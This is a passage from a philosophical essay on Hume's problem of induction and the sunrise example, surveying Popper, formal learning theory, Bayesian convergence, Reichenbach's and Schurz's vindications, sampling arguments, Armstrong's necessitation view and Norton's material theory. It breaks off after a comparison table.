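Popper also held that every law has probability 0, but he did not think this threatened science, because he thought science had never used induction. In his view, scientists guess at a law, deduce predictions from it and try to refute it. A failed prediction refutes the law by deduction alone. A law that survives severe tests is "corroborated", which means only that it has survived them. He wanted laws that rule out a great deal, because these are easy to test, and the more a law rules out, the less probable it is. By this standard G is a good conjecture, because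 a single dark morning would refute it, and scientists can keep it without calling it probable.

Frey (2026), in the *Skeptic* article *The Problem of Induction*, restates the view that science can do without induction. He lists tools that Hume's argument doesn't affect, including making guesses, deducing predictions and checking them. He also retells Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects the farmer to go on feeding it, until the day the farmer kills it for dinner. The daily feedings fit the chicken's expectation, but they also fit the possibility that the farmer was fattening it for slaughter. Frey's lesson is that the chicken should have examined its model of the situation.

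This advice helps a chicken that can find out what farmers do, but it helps less with G and L, which have passed exactly the same tests. L is also as easy to refute as G, since a sunrise in 2100 would refute it, and it predicts as much about the future. A follower of Popper can object that L doesn't explain why the sun should stop rising in 2100. That is a sensible reason to dislike L, but it doesn't come from how L has fared in tests. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, adds that working scientists do use induction. The US National Academy of Sciences relied on it throughout its defence of evolutionary theory, as did the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in defending climate science.

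### Acting on a well-tested theory

The hardest question for Popper concerns action. *Rational Prediction* (Salmon 1981) begins with a physicist on an airplane who bet a flight attendant that a child's helium balloon would drift forward at takeoff. It did, and he won a free drink. If he had only wanted to test a theory, a false prediction would have taught him as much as a true one, but he needed a true one to win the drink.

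Someone deciding whether to sow wheat needs a true prediction. "The sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until today and never again" have both survived every test, but they support different decisions. Popper advised acting on the best-tested theory, yet he insisted that a theory's corroboration describes only its past performance and implies nothing about its future. Salmon objects that if a good test record is a reason to expect success tomorrow, Popper is using induction. If it isn't, Popper has given no reason to act on the tested theory rather than any other.

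Popper's colleague John Watkins replied that a person who has to act should choose the better corroborated theory, since there is nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that one could also toss a coin or pick the theory whose statement has fewer letters. Watkins must mean that there is no other *rational* basis, and this assumes that corroboration is one. Popper's own reply was that nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon observed that if all methods equally lack justification, a person could defend trusting fortune cookies in the same way. Watkins later tried to show, without induction, that relying on corroboration succeeds best over the whole of human history. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) objects that people need a method that will succeed from now on, since they cannot act in the past.

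Other Popperians reject the demand itself. Popper said that we should not rely on any theory, only prefer the best tested one. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) treats the belief that the world has regularities as one more conjecture, which we may keep for as long as it withstands criticism. In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Frederick (2020) concedes that Popper's advice to the person of action contradicts his rejection of induction, and proposes a purely negative answer to the practical problem too. Miller called it "utterly pointless" to ask falsificationism to justify its own success. In an exchange of letters with Miller, the critic Jonathan Lieberson replied that he had asked for reasons to adopt the method, not a proof that it works.

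Lieberson's request seems fair. A Popperian can refuse it without contradiction, but then cannot tell the farmer why "the sun rises every day" is a better guide to sowing than "the sun rises until tonight".

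## Guarantees about the method: convergence in the limit and optimal prediction

Even if a record of sunrises gives the farmer no reason to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, he may still have a reason to prefer one method of forming beliefs to another. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took this approach in the late nineteenth century. He imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day, checks his prediction for a while longer, and provisionally accepts that it will rise every half-day forever. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2024) recounts that Peirce defended the Greek's method, which "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into", rather than claiming that the record made the Greek's conclusion probable.

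In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold turned this idea into a branch of mathematics, formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly developed at length in the 1990s. Its basic question is whether some method would reach the true answer in every world the inquirer considers possible. For the sunrise, a world is an endless sequence of mornings, each with or without a sunrise.

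### Refuting "always", and why nobody can verify it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a hypothesis refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite record eventually contradicts it, and verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite record eventually implies it.

G, the claim that the sun rises every day forever, is refutable. If it is false, there is a first morning without a sunrise, and the record through that morning contradicts G. G is not verifiable, which also has a short proof.

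1. Suppose that a record of n sunrises in n days implied G.
2. Consider a world in which the sun rises on the first n mornings and fails on the next.
3. After n mornings, people in that world have exactly this record.
4. G is false in that world, so the record does not imply G.
5. This holds for every n, so no finite record implies G.

The proof needs only the premise that the world in step 2 is possible. It uses no probabilities and no uniformity principle. Someone already sure that the sun either always rises or never does could verify G on the first morning, because he has ruled out every world like the one in step 2.

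G differs in this respect from Goodman's dated rivals. Suppose the sun either rises forever or stops for good on some date. The claim that it stops on 1 January 2100 is then both refutable and verifiable, since the first missing sunrise would settle it. Only G would take forever to verify. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is also verifiable, but only when the sun rises, which is too late for anyone who had to decide today whether to sow.

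### At most one change of mind

Suppose an observer answers "always" from the first day and switches permanently to "not always" on the first morning without a sunrise. If G is true, she is right from the start. If the sun first fails to rise on day k, she is wrong until day k and right from then on. In either case she ends with the true answer after at most one change of mind.

A skeptic who answers only when the record implies an answer will never be wrong. But if the sun rises forever, he will never answer the question of whether it always will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this criticism accepts his main point, that after any number of sunrises the sun could fail to rise the next morning. He fails because nobody can correctly conclude that the sun will always rise without risking being wrong.

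Any method that would reach the truth if the sun rose forever may have to change its answer. It must answer "always" at some point, say after m sunrises, and if the sun fails to rise the next morning, that answer is wrong and must change. No one can name in advance a number of days by which a method will be right in every world. For any n, the world where the sun always rises and the world where it first fails on day n+1 produce the same record for n days, so the method gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

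The observer can therefore be certain that she will settle on the truth, but as long as the sun keeps rising, she can't be certain that she already has. She will know if her one change of mind comes, because the sun will not have risen, but until then she can never rule it out. William James expressed this as "no bell tolls". In the classification of certainty used here, her claim about her method cannot be false, given the worlds she allows, but she has no such assurance about G.

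Some philosophers treat a guarantee of this kind as a reason to believe the answer itself. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) assigns each person a tolerance for changes of mind. Roughly, she has an inductive reason to believe a claim if she can accept it on true evidence and be sure of settling the matter in the limit, without needless changes of mind or more changes than she tolerates. On this account, someone prepared to change her mind once has a reason to believe G, but someone who insists on never retracting a belief does not. This seems to describe the difference between the bold observer and the skeptic accurately, but it makes the reason depend on how much the person minds being wrong.

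### What the long run requires today

Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that guarantees about the long run are no guide to the short run. A man might answer "not always" every day until 1 January 2100 and then, if the sun has never failed to rise, switch to "always" and follow the bold observer. He too ends up with the true answer in every world, though until 2100 he denies G on the basis of an unbroken run of sunrises.

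Lin, simplifying an idea of Putnam's, replies by requiring more than eventual success. The method must also be stable, meaning that its user never gives up the true answer after reaching it. Suppose the sun first fails to rise in 2150. The man in the example holds the true answer until 2100, gives it up for fifty years, and returns to it when the sun fails to rise. The bold observer can't lose the true answer this way, because she gives up "always" only when a missing sunrise has shown it to be false.

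A stable method that reaches the truth in every world never gives the answer "not always" during an unbroken run of sunrises. If it did and the sun kept rising, it would eventually have to change to "always", say on day m. But in the world where the sun first fails to rise on day m+1, "not always" was true, so the method gave up the truth and is not stable. Requiring both stability and convergence in the long run therefore rules out a particular answer today. Lin argues more generally that a justified method must meet the highest achievable standard of convergence for the question.

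This only partly answers Carnap. Someone who withholds judgment for a million years and then answers "always" is stable and reaches the truth in every world. Under the two conditions, the farmer may not conclude from past sunrises that the sun will fail one day, but he may withhold judgment.

When evidence comes by chance, bad luck can lead anyone to abandon a true answer, so a weaker condition is needed. Lin reports that Konstantin Genin replaces stability with the requirement that the chance of giving the true answer never drop by much as the sample grows. The bold observer meets this requirement in the constant-chance model. If the sun's daily chance of rising is 0.999999, the chance that she has concluded "not always" is about 63 percent after a million days and keeps increasing. If the sun's daily chance of rising is exactly 1, she is right throughout.

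### Mornings that nobody observes

The bold observer's guarantee depends on her seeing any failure that occurs. Suppose she sleeps through some mornings and never learns what happened. Her record will forever be the same in a world where the sun rises every morning as in one where it fails only on a morning when she is asleep, so whatever answer she settles on is wrong in one of them. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, calls worlds of the second sort Cartesian scenarios, after Descartes's demon, and gives the example of a demon who always hides a white raven behind the person counting ravens. Learning theorists had usually excluded such worlds by assumption.

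Lin keeps them and lowers the standard as little as possible. Nobody can reach the truth in every world, so for each answer, Lin asks for the truth in *almost* every world where that answer is true. "Almost" is defined as in topology, where a set of worlds is negligible if every finite record can continue in a way that rules out the whole set. Among the worlds where G is false, the Cartesian scenarios are negligible, because after any run of sunrises the observer could see a failure the next morning. The bold observer fails to reach the truth only in those scenarios, while the permanent skeptic fails in every world where G is true.

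This condition does not exclude every perverse method. Lin describes a person who denies that all ravens are black for as long as he has observed nothing but black ravens, and who otherwise behaves normally. He goes wrong in only a negligible set of worlds. So Lin also requires that the method be stable and that no other method succeed in all the same worlds and more. Some methods meet all three conditions, and anyone who follows one settles on "always" if the unbroken record continues and never answers "not always" before seeing a failure. Lin warns that this does not permit us to ignore negligible worlds, because every single world, including the actual one, is negligible by this definition.

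In the doctoral thesis *What a Theory of Induction Could Be* (Australian National University, 2026), Strasser argues that Lin's argument fails because it faces a version of Goodman's riddle. To see how such a riddle can arise, let W be the claim that the sun rises on exactly those mornings when the observer is awake. Like G, W fits every unbroken record, and one observed failure refutes it. If we ask whether W is true, the possible worlds have the same structure as when we ask about G, so Lin's conditions favour settling on W. But if the observer sleeps through even one morning, W and G cannot both be true.

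We could instead ask a single question with three answers: G, W or neither. Then no method reaches the truth in almost every world under each answer, because the records are the same under G and W, and a method can settle on only one of them for any given record. Lin acknowledges that the account gives no advice about problems this hard. So the account seems to support G over its denial only if we have already decided not to treat W as a separate answer.

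### What Bayesians expect of themselves

Convergence theorems also exist for credences. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved a classic one, which *Deceptive Credences* (2020) states in words. For any hypothesis about an endless sequence of observations, the agent's posterior goes to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences to which she gave probability 0. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for hypotheses stated in a formal language that includes arithmetic.

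If the sun rises forever, an observer with Haldane's prior approaches a credence of 1 in G, while one with Laplace's prior stays at 0. Doob's theorem applies to Laplace's observer too. She fails to learn the truth about G only in the world where the sun always rises, and the theorem allows this exception because her prior gives that world probability 0. Before the first morning, she is therefore certain that she will learn the truth about G, even though she never will if G is true.

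The theorem therefore describes the agent's confidence in herself and gives her no outside assurance. According to Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, Brian Skyrms held that it makes no sense for such an agent to ask why she should believe that the real world lies outside the exceptional set. The probabilities in the theorem are her own degrees of belief, so she already believes this with credence 1.

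Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers this a defect ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His argument applies to questions harder than G, such as whether the sun will fail on only finitely many mornings, which no finite record can verify or refute. An agent is open-minded about this hypothesis if, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would bring her credence in it to 1/2 or more and another would bring it below 1/2. A demon could show her mornings that raise her credence to 1/2 or more, then others that lower it below 1/2, and repeat this forever, so that she never settles on an answer.

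Belot proves that worlds like this, where an open-minded agent never settles, are typical by the topological standard. Any finite record can continue in a way that forces her to change her mind again, so it can also continue in a way that makes her change her mind at least k times, for any k. The worlds where she does settle form a meagre set, which means that an endless list of negligible sets can cover them. Yet she is certain in advance that she will settle on the truth. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

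How serious this is depends on whether the topological standard should matter to someone assigning probabilities. A fair coin tossed forever has probability 1 of giving heads half the time in the long run, but the sequences that do so form a meagre set. Someone who revised her credences to match the topology would have to stop expecting heads half the time. Simon Huttegger, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, replies to Belot that topology is a theory of closeness and probability a theory of rational belief, and that the two need not agree. That seems right, though the agent is still certain she will succeed on a question where a demon could defeat her.

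*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) offers another reply, which interprets the theorems as being about learning from a very large but finite number of observations, all that anyone will ever have. *Bayesian Humility* (2016) proposes dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive claims add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without that rule, an agent may admit that she could fail in the long run.

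But this humility can prevent someone from learning from experience. Without countable additivity, someone could give G a probability of 1/2, give the claim that the sun will someday fail to rise the other 1/2, and still give probability 0 to its first failing on any particular day. Every finite run of sunrises then has probability 1 for them, so no run is evidence of anything, and their credence in G stays at 1/2 forever. *Deceptive Credences* criticizes such proposals differently, arguing that the credences they permit are deceptive rather than modest.

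Belot's objection does not affect G itself. If an agent's probabilities are countably additive, and she gives G a positive prior and every finite record a probability above 0, her posterior for G converges to the truth in every world. It rises toward 1 if the sun always rises, and it drops to 0 on the first morning the sun doesn't rise.

### Reichenbach's vindication

There is no such guarantee for predicting mornings one at a time. For any rule that predicts tomorrow's outcome from the record so far, there is a possible world in which the rule is wrong every day, because each morning's outcome is the opposite of its prediction. Putnam used a construction of this kind against Carnap's inductive logic in 1963.

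In the 1930s the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but he tried to show that it will succeed if any method will. He compared the inductive reasoner to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a gravely ill patient, but who says that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. For Reichenbach, the aim of induction is to find the limiting frequency of an event, which is the value that its observed frequency approaches as observations continue without end. His rule is to use the frequency observed so far as the estimate of that limit.

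The argument follows from the definition of a limit. If the frequency of sunrises has a limit, then for any margin we choose, there is a day after which the observed frequency stays within that margin of the limit, and so does the rule's estimate. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Hence if any method can find the limiting frequency, induction can. Schulte's *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005) presents learning theory as a generalization of this argument, with Putnam extending it from frequencies to other kinds of hypotheses.

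But countless other rules share the property. One takes the observed frequency, subtracts 1,800,000/n after n days, and replaces any negative result with 0. After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, it estimates the limiting frequency at about 0.014, meaning that the sun will rise on about 1.4% of days in the long run. The amount subtracted shrinks toward 0, so the rule's estimates converge to the limit whenever Reichenbach's do. Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer either estimate today.

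Even knowing the correct limit would help the farmer little. If the sun failed to rise on each of the next million mornings and rose on every morning after that, its limiting frequency would still be 1. Carnap originally made his complaint about the short run against Reichenbach, and it applies with more force here than to learning theory, because a limiting frequency places no constraint on whether the sun rises tomorrow.

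Reichenbach also considered a clairvoyant who predicts without using induction. He argued that we could find out whether to trust her only by induction from her record of successes. The Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz built a much stronger argument on this remark.

### Schurz and the record of every method

Schurz calls his proposal meta-induction. Ordinary induction, which he calls object-induction, predicts future events from past events. Meta-induction instead combines the forecasts of different predictors, such as inductivists, clairvoyants and readers of tea leaves, and weights each forecast by its predictor's past success. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* explains that Schurz refines Reichenbach's argument with results from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning.

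In a standard version, each of N methods gives a number from 0 to 1 every day as its forecast of a sunrise. The day's outcome is 1 if the sun rises and 0 if it doesn't, and a method's error is the distance between its forecast and the outcome. Every method starts with weight 1. After each day, the meta-inductivist multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × error), where η is a small positive number she chooses. Her own forecast is the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.

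Let L be her total error after n days and L* the total error of the best method in the pool. We can bound L − L* by tracking the pool's total weight.

1. The total weight starts at N. At the end it is at least the weight of the best method, e^(−ηL*).
2. Her error on any day is the weighted average of the methods' errors. By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, a day on which she errs by ℓ leaves the total weight at no more than e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was. So after n days it is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²n/8).
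3. Putting the two together gives L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηn/8.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / n), which gives

L ≤ L* + √((n/2) × ln N).

The extra error is called regret. With ten methods, it is at most 33.9 over 1,000 days, or about 0.034 a day, and at most about 1,450 over Laplace's 1,826,213 days, or 0.0008 a day. If she does not know n in advance, she has to adjust η as she goes, and the bound roughly doubles. The regret per day still goes to 0 as n grows.

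Suppose the pool contains only an inductivist, who forecasts 1 every day, and a counter-inductivist, who forecasts 0, and the sun rises on all of 1,000 days. The meta-inductivist starts at 0.5. Her forecast is 0.68 after ten sunrises and 0.9994 after a hundred. The inductivist's total error over the thousand days is 0. The meta-inductivist's is about 9.6, which is below the guaranteed upper limit of 18.6.

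The bound holds in every possible world, with no assumptions about uniformity, constant chances or prior probabilities, which makes it a far better answer to Hume than Reichenbach's. It also covers finite numbers of days, so Carnap's complaint has less force. But it compares the meta-inductivist only with the other methods in her pool, and they may all do badly. Suppose the sun fails to rise whenever she thinks a sunrise more likely than not, and rises otherwise. Her error is then at least 0.5 a day, and the bound implies that over 1,000 days with ten methods, even the best method in the pool has a total error of at least 466.

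The optimality result is compatible with David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems because in most worlds no method in the pool does much better than guessing, so a method nearly as good as the best of them is also little better than guessing. Wolpert claimed that Schurz's account favours a prior that, like Laplace's, makes every frequency of sunrises equally likely. Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. Schurz is plainly right about this, since no prior appears in the proof.

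The step from meta-induction to ordinary induction is more doubtful. Schurz argues that ordinary induction has had by far the best record of prediction, so the meta-inductivist should now follow it. This argument would be circular without an independent reason to be guided by past success, which the optimality proof is supposed to provide. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, found no convincing argument that the justification transfers to ordinary induction. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, also argues against this step and denies that Schurz has shown that meta-induction selects ordinary induction in our world.

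Rival methods like those Goodman described can make the meta-inductivist's forecast uninformative. Suppose her pool includes a man who has forecast a sunrise every day so far but forecasts darkness from tomorrow on. His record is as perfect as the inductivist's, so he has the same weight. If no other method has significant weight, the meta-inductivist's forecast for tomorrow is 0.5. The bound still holds, because an error of 0.5 on a single day is a small part of the regret it allows. She is nearly optimal over thousands of days but as undecided about tomorrow as someone who never learned anything. She can exclude the man from her pool, but she needs a reason other than his record.

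Another question is which methods belong in the pool. Bakshi mentions Sterkenburg's earlier criticism that the optimality result does not deal properly with a pool that grows as people invent new methods, and Arnold's doubts about what optimality means when infinitely many methods are available. The methods' track records can also be disputed. The Stoics defended divination by citing its past successes, and a meta-inductivist who accepted their reports would have given the diviners considerable weight.

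Sterkenburg thinks the argument comes close to justifying induction, but that it justifies staying with induction only for now, because another method could have the better record tomorrow. This matters for G, since a person can follow the inductivist's forecast every day without ever asserting that the sun will rise forever. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds by extending the account from predictions to generalizations, but concedes that laws meant to hold forever need principles that go beyond predictive success.

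## Sampling, laws of nature and what is known about the sun

Meta-induction may show a person whose forecasts to follow, but it doesn't connect the mornings she has seen with those she hasn't. In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), the American philosopher Donald Cary Williams tried to make that connection by arithmetic alone. David Stove developed the argument in 1986, and Campbell and Franklin defend it against its most common objection in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004).

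### Most samples resemble their population

Suppose a barrel holds a hundred balls, ninety-nine of them red, and you take one out without looking. If you know nothing else, you should be 99 percent confident that it is red. Williams treated this kind of reasoning as a branch of logic. The premises would imply that your ball is red if all hundred were, and they support that conclusion slightly less strongly when ninety-nine are. He then applied the same reasoning to samples.

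1. Imagine every sample of 3,000 that someone could take from a large population of mornings.
2. Whatever the proportion of sunrises in the population, most of these samples have nearly the same proportion.
3. The record of observed mornings is one of these samples.
4. So the record probably has nearly the same proportion of sunrises as the population.

Step 2 is a theorem. If a fraction p of the population are sunrises, the proportion in a sample of n typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/n), the standard deviation. This is largest when p is 1/2. For n = 3,000 it is then about 0.91 percentage points, so two points is about 2.2 standard deviations, and about 97 percent of samples fall within two points of p. The share is higher for any other p, so well over 95 percent of samples of 3,000 are within two points of the true proportion, whether the population has a million members or a trillion.

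Someone who has seen the sun rise on 3,000 out of 3,000 mornings can infer that it probably rises on at least 98 percent of all mornings, because a sample of that size is probably within two percentage points of the population. With Laplace's 1,826,213 mornings, over 99 percent of samples lie within a tenth of a percentage point, so the minimum rises to 99.9 percent.

This still falls far short of G. Suppose the sun fails to rise on exactly one morning in the next five billion years. About 999,999 in every million samples of 1,826,213 mornings from that period would contain only sunrises. An unbroken sample is almost exactly as likely with one exception as with none, so the arithmetic supports "nearly always" but cannot distinguish it from "always". It also applies only to finite populations, as Campbell and Franklin acknowledge. If the mornings go on forever, there can be infinitely many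 samples that match the population and infinitely many that don't, so "most samples" can no longer be defined by counting.

### Are past mornings a fair sample?

Many critics have objected that the theorem is about all possible samples, but our sample was not drawn at random. Every morning on record is in the past, and no method of observation could have included one from 2100. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto made the same point with ravens. If most ravens were white but the white ones lived in remote places, people would keep getting black samples, even though most possible samples would be mostly white.

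Campbell and Franklin reply that a sample doesn't have to be random. If you decide in advance to take ball number 85 from the barrel, your method is not random, and repeating it would produce the same ball every time. You should still be 99 percent confident that the ball is red, unless you have some reason to think that number 85 is unusual. If you learn that a dog trained to avoid red balls will make the choice, you should lose that confidence. But the mere possibility that somebody has trained the dog to avoid red balls is not a reason to lose it, since somebody could equally have trained it to avoid any other color. Williams called the demand for proof that a sample is unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", because we would already have to know what the population is like to meet it.

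They add that people who insist on random samples use the same kind of inference themselves, reasoning that most large random samples match their population, that this is a large random sample, and that it therefore probably matches. They see no reason why the inference should stop working when the word "random" is removed, since the premises are still true.

Another critic, Bipin Indurkhya, objects to inferences about the future in particular. He says that to draw conclusions about ravens from 8000 BC to AD 12,000, we would need a sample spread evenly over those years. Campbell and Franklin answer that there is no reason, prior to experience, to think that samples bunched together in time are less typical than others. They also point out that most generalizations from bunched samples have held up. This second point answers an objection based on experience, but it would be circular against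 Hume because it relies on how past generalizations turned out.

Their defense seems right that a lottery isn't needed. A different step looks weaker. Henderson relates an objection by the philosopher Ian Hacking, who distinguished two meanings of "probably". The theorem shows that people who say "my sample matches its population" will usually be right. It doesn't follow that the statement is credible on each occasion, after a person has seen what her sample contains. (The same gap troubles statisticians' confidence intervals.)

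An observer who treats all sequences of mornings as equally probable can accept the theorem and still conclude that her sample is unrepresentative. Suppose there are a million mornings in all and she has seen 3,000, every one with a sunrise. She expects half of the other 997,000 to have one, so she puts the total at about 501,500, or just over 50 percent. Before looking, she was over 95 percent confident that her sample would come within two percentage points of the population, and now she concludes that she drew one of the rare samples that don't. Campbell and Franklin can rightly say that she has no good reason to favor populations that are half sunrise, but this reply depends on a judgment about which populations are likely, and the arithmetic was meant to work without one.

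### Inferring a law

If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, we infer that something about the coin makes it land heads, and so we expect more heads. David Armstrong, John Foster and Laurence BonJour have each defended induction in a similar way, arguing that an unbroken run would be an enormous coincidence unless something in nature required it, so we should infer that something does.

In Armstrong's 1983 version, a law of nature is a relation between properties in which having one property necessitates having another. If it is a law that all F's are G's, then being F makes a thing G.

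1. All observed F's have been G's, and the best explanation is that being F necessitates being G.
2. If being F necessitates being G, then unobserved F's are G's too.

Step 2 is a deduction, so any uncertainty must come from step 1. Armstrong thought inferring the best explanation was simply "part of what it is to be rational". He also thought only someone who believes in necessity can take step 1. A person who thinks a law is just a regularity would have to explain the observed sunrises by saying that the sun rises on all observed and unobserved mornings. That statement repeats what needed explaining and adds a claim about unobserved mornings, which is irrelevant to the observed ones.

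Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, accepts for the sake of argument that necessity is the best explanation of a regularity that holds across all of time. But we know only that the regularity has held until now, and "F and G have been necessarily connected so far" explains that equally well without implying anything about tomorrow. She imagines a god who glues two properties together at the beginning of time, gets bored after a few billion years and takes the glue off.

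One can object that a necessity that can end is not a necessity. But Beebee points out that Armstrong thought his laws contingent, so that properties joined in our world are separate in other possible worlds, and that he allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws. The philosopher Brian Ellis ties necessity to what things are. On his view, nothing counts as an electron unless it repels other electrons, so electrons can't change their behavior. But the particles we have met might not be electrons. They might belong to some other kind that has behaved the same way so far and will stop tomorrow.

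Foster's reply is more persuasive. He thought a law restricted to one period "inherently more puzzling" than one without a limit, because we would want to know why that moment should be special. Beebee answers that her explanation doesn't specify a special moment. Similarly, a striker's injury is a good explanation of why Liverpool haven't scored this season, though it leaves open when he will be back. She adds that a skeptic has no reason to find change more puzzling than constancy.

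Foster seems right about how scientists judge explanations. No physicist would take seriously a theory on which the law of gravity lapses next Tuesday for no reason. But a preference for laws with no time limit is very close to the uniformity principle, so anyone who doubts the principle will doubt the preference too. *On Induction* (2013) maintains that Armstrong's solution would survive even if Beebee's explanation were as good as his, while *Necessarily the old riddle* concludes, partly for her reasons, that necessary connections don't solve the problem. Anyone who thinks the two explanations are equally good still has to say why we should choose the one that covers tomorrow.

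Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, grants that neither side can convince a skeptic but thinks that believers in necessity are in the more comfortable position. He borrows an example from Galen Strawson, in which a random device sets the color of every pixel on a computer screen ten times a second. By a fluke, the screen seems to show a woman walking into a house and putting a kettle on. Someone who knows about the device shouldn't expect the kettle to boil. Cheese consumption in the United States closely matched the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets between 2000 and 2009, but nobody expects the match to last, because nothing explains it. Bhogal asks why people who think nature's regularities are equally unexplained expect them to continue.

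Bhogal admits this simple argument fails, since someone who rejects necessity can still say that deeper regularities explain the ones we observe. He thinks a revised version succeeds. If it does, it gives a reason to believe in necessity, but only to people who already trust induction.

The deduction in step 2 is also less useful for the sun than it looks. Armstrong distinguished "iron" laws, which have no exceptions, from "oaken" laws, which hold unless something interferes. Sunrise is at best an oaken regularity. A rotating body keeps rotating unless something acts on it, and no law implies that nothing will act on the earth tonight. Even someone certain of every law of physics would need particular facts about what is near the earth to predict a sunrise.

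### Facts in place of rules

John Norton's account of induction relies mainly on particular facts. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while in other cases countless instances without an exception hardly help. Norton quotes the question in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* and answers that it depends on what we know about the subject. Marie Curie, for example, inferred from one sample of radium chloride that every sample would form crystals of the same kind. One sample was enough because nineteenth-century scientists had discovered how crystalline substances behave.

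This view, the material theory of induction, holds that no rule of the form "expect what has always happened" works everywhere. Facts about the particular case warrant each good induction. Norton argues that Hume's problem then never arises, because the circularity appears only when someone has to defend a universal rule by using that same rule. The theory also puts him at odds with Williams. In a 2025 summary of the book, Norton counts random selection among the facts that warrant an inference from a sample to a population.

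Norton objects that no facts warrant Laplace's sunrise calculation. It assumes that mornings are independent, but only a cataclysm could stop the sunrises, and it would stop them all. Someone seriously worried about a cataclysm should find out how many stray bodies there are in our part of the galaxy. Laplace's assumptions do fit Norton's example of tossing a coin taken at random from an urn where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common, but very little in nature resembles that urn.

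Human waking is a good test of Laplace's rule because we have mortality figures. The American tables Norton uses give a twenty-year-old man a probability of 0.998827 of surviving the next year, or about one chance in 311,000 of not waking on a given morning. For a woman of a hundred, the chance is about one in 1,017. Laplace's rule, applied to the number of mornings on which each has woken, gives about one in 7,300 for the man and one in 36,500 for the woman. The rule is wrong by a factor of more than thirty in each case, and it wrongly implies that the woman is more likely to wake than the man.

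Norton also asks whether, after n successes of an unspecified kind and with no background knowledge, the next trial will succeed. He thinks we cannot say. Even a uniform prior commits us to definite claims, for example that the chance of success is ninety-nine times as likely to lie between 0 and 0.99 as between 0.99 and 1. Someone who tried to avoid such claims by using every possible prior at once would learn nothing, because her probability for the next sunrise would range from 0 to 1 both before the first morning and after the millionth.

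### What supports the facts?

A fact can warrant an induction only if it is true, and people learn such facts by further inductions, which need facts of their own. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell followed this chain from the sunrise to the laws of motion. He granted that the evidence for the laws goes beyond sunrises, which are only one instance of them, but all of that evidence also comes from the past.

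Norton answers that the chain would be a problem if each fact needed support from a more general one, because we would run out of more general facts. In real sciences, he argues, support runs in all directions. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to check dates from historical records, and they used historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating. Norton compares this with an arch, in which each side holds up the other. A builder has to prop up the stones until the arch is complete, and scientists similarly adopt a hypothesis provisionally and must then find independent support for it. When a critic asked how finite experience could support claims of infinite scope, Norton replied in 2025 that scientists treat those claims in the same way.

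His main illustration is the conservation of energy, which is supported by results from across physics. In a lecture given in the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and in each case found that when one capacity for work disappeared, another took its place. James Joule had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism later implied the same conservation law, and Einstein connected it with the conservation of mass.

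Norton accepts that this network contains circles, but he considers a circle harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. The matter does seem undecided for tomorrow's sunrise. If we add "until midnight tonight" to every law of physics, the altered laws support one another as well as the originals do, and they fit all the same observations. Norton thinks that rival systems can't coexist for long, because new evidence will favor one of them, and its advantage will grow. But no evidence can favor the original laws or the altered ones before midnight.

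Norton could object that the midnight clause is unsupported, since nothing else in science suggests that tonight is special. That is a good reason for a scientist to ignore it, but a skeptic will say that our only reason for thinking tonight is ordinary is that earlier nights were. The material theory seems to explain how scientists tell good inductions from bad ones much better than it answers Hume. It also doesn't promise certainty. In his 2026 replies to critics, Norton writes that there is no simple demonstration that a mature science is secure, and that people can only check it part by part, as they would inspect an enormous building designed by many architects.

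### What astronomy adds to the record

Laplace thought that someone who knows astronomy can be far surer that the sun will rise tomorrow than his calculation allows, because she understands what governs days and seasons and sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". A rough estimate supports this, since stopping the earth's rotation would take about as much energy as the sun radiates in nine minutes. Any body able to do this by tomorrow morning would have to be enormous and already close, and astronomers would have noticed its pull on the planets.

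Astronomy does more than raise the probability of the next sunrise. The table compares it with Laplace's and Haldane's ways of counting, both applied to Laplace's record. Haldane's method gives G a prior of 1/2.

| | A sunrise tomorrow | Every day for a million years | Every day forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.9999995 | about 0.005 | 0 |
| Haldane's prior | short of 1 by 3 in 10 trillion | 0.9999995 | 0.9999995 |
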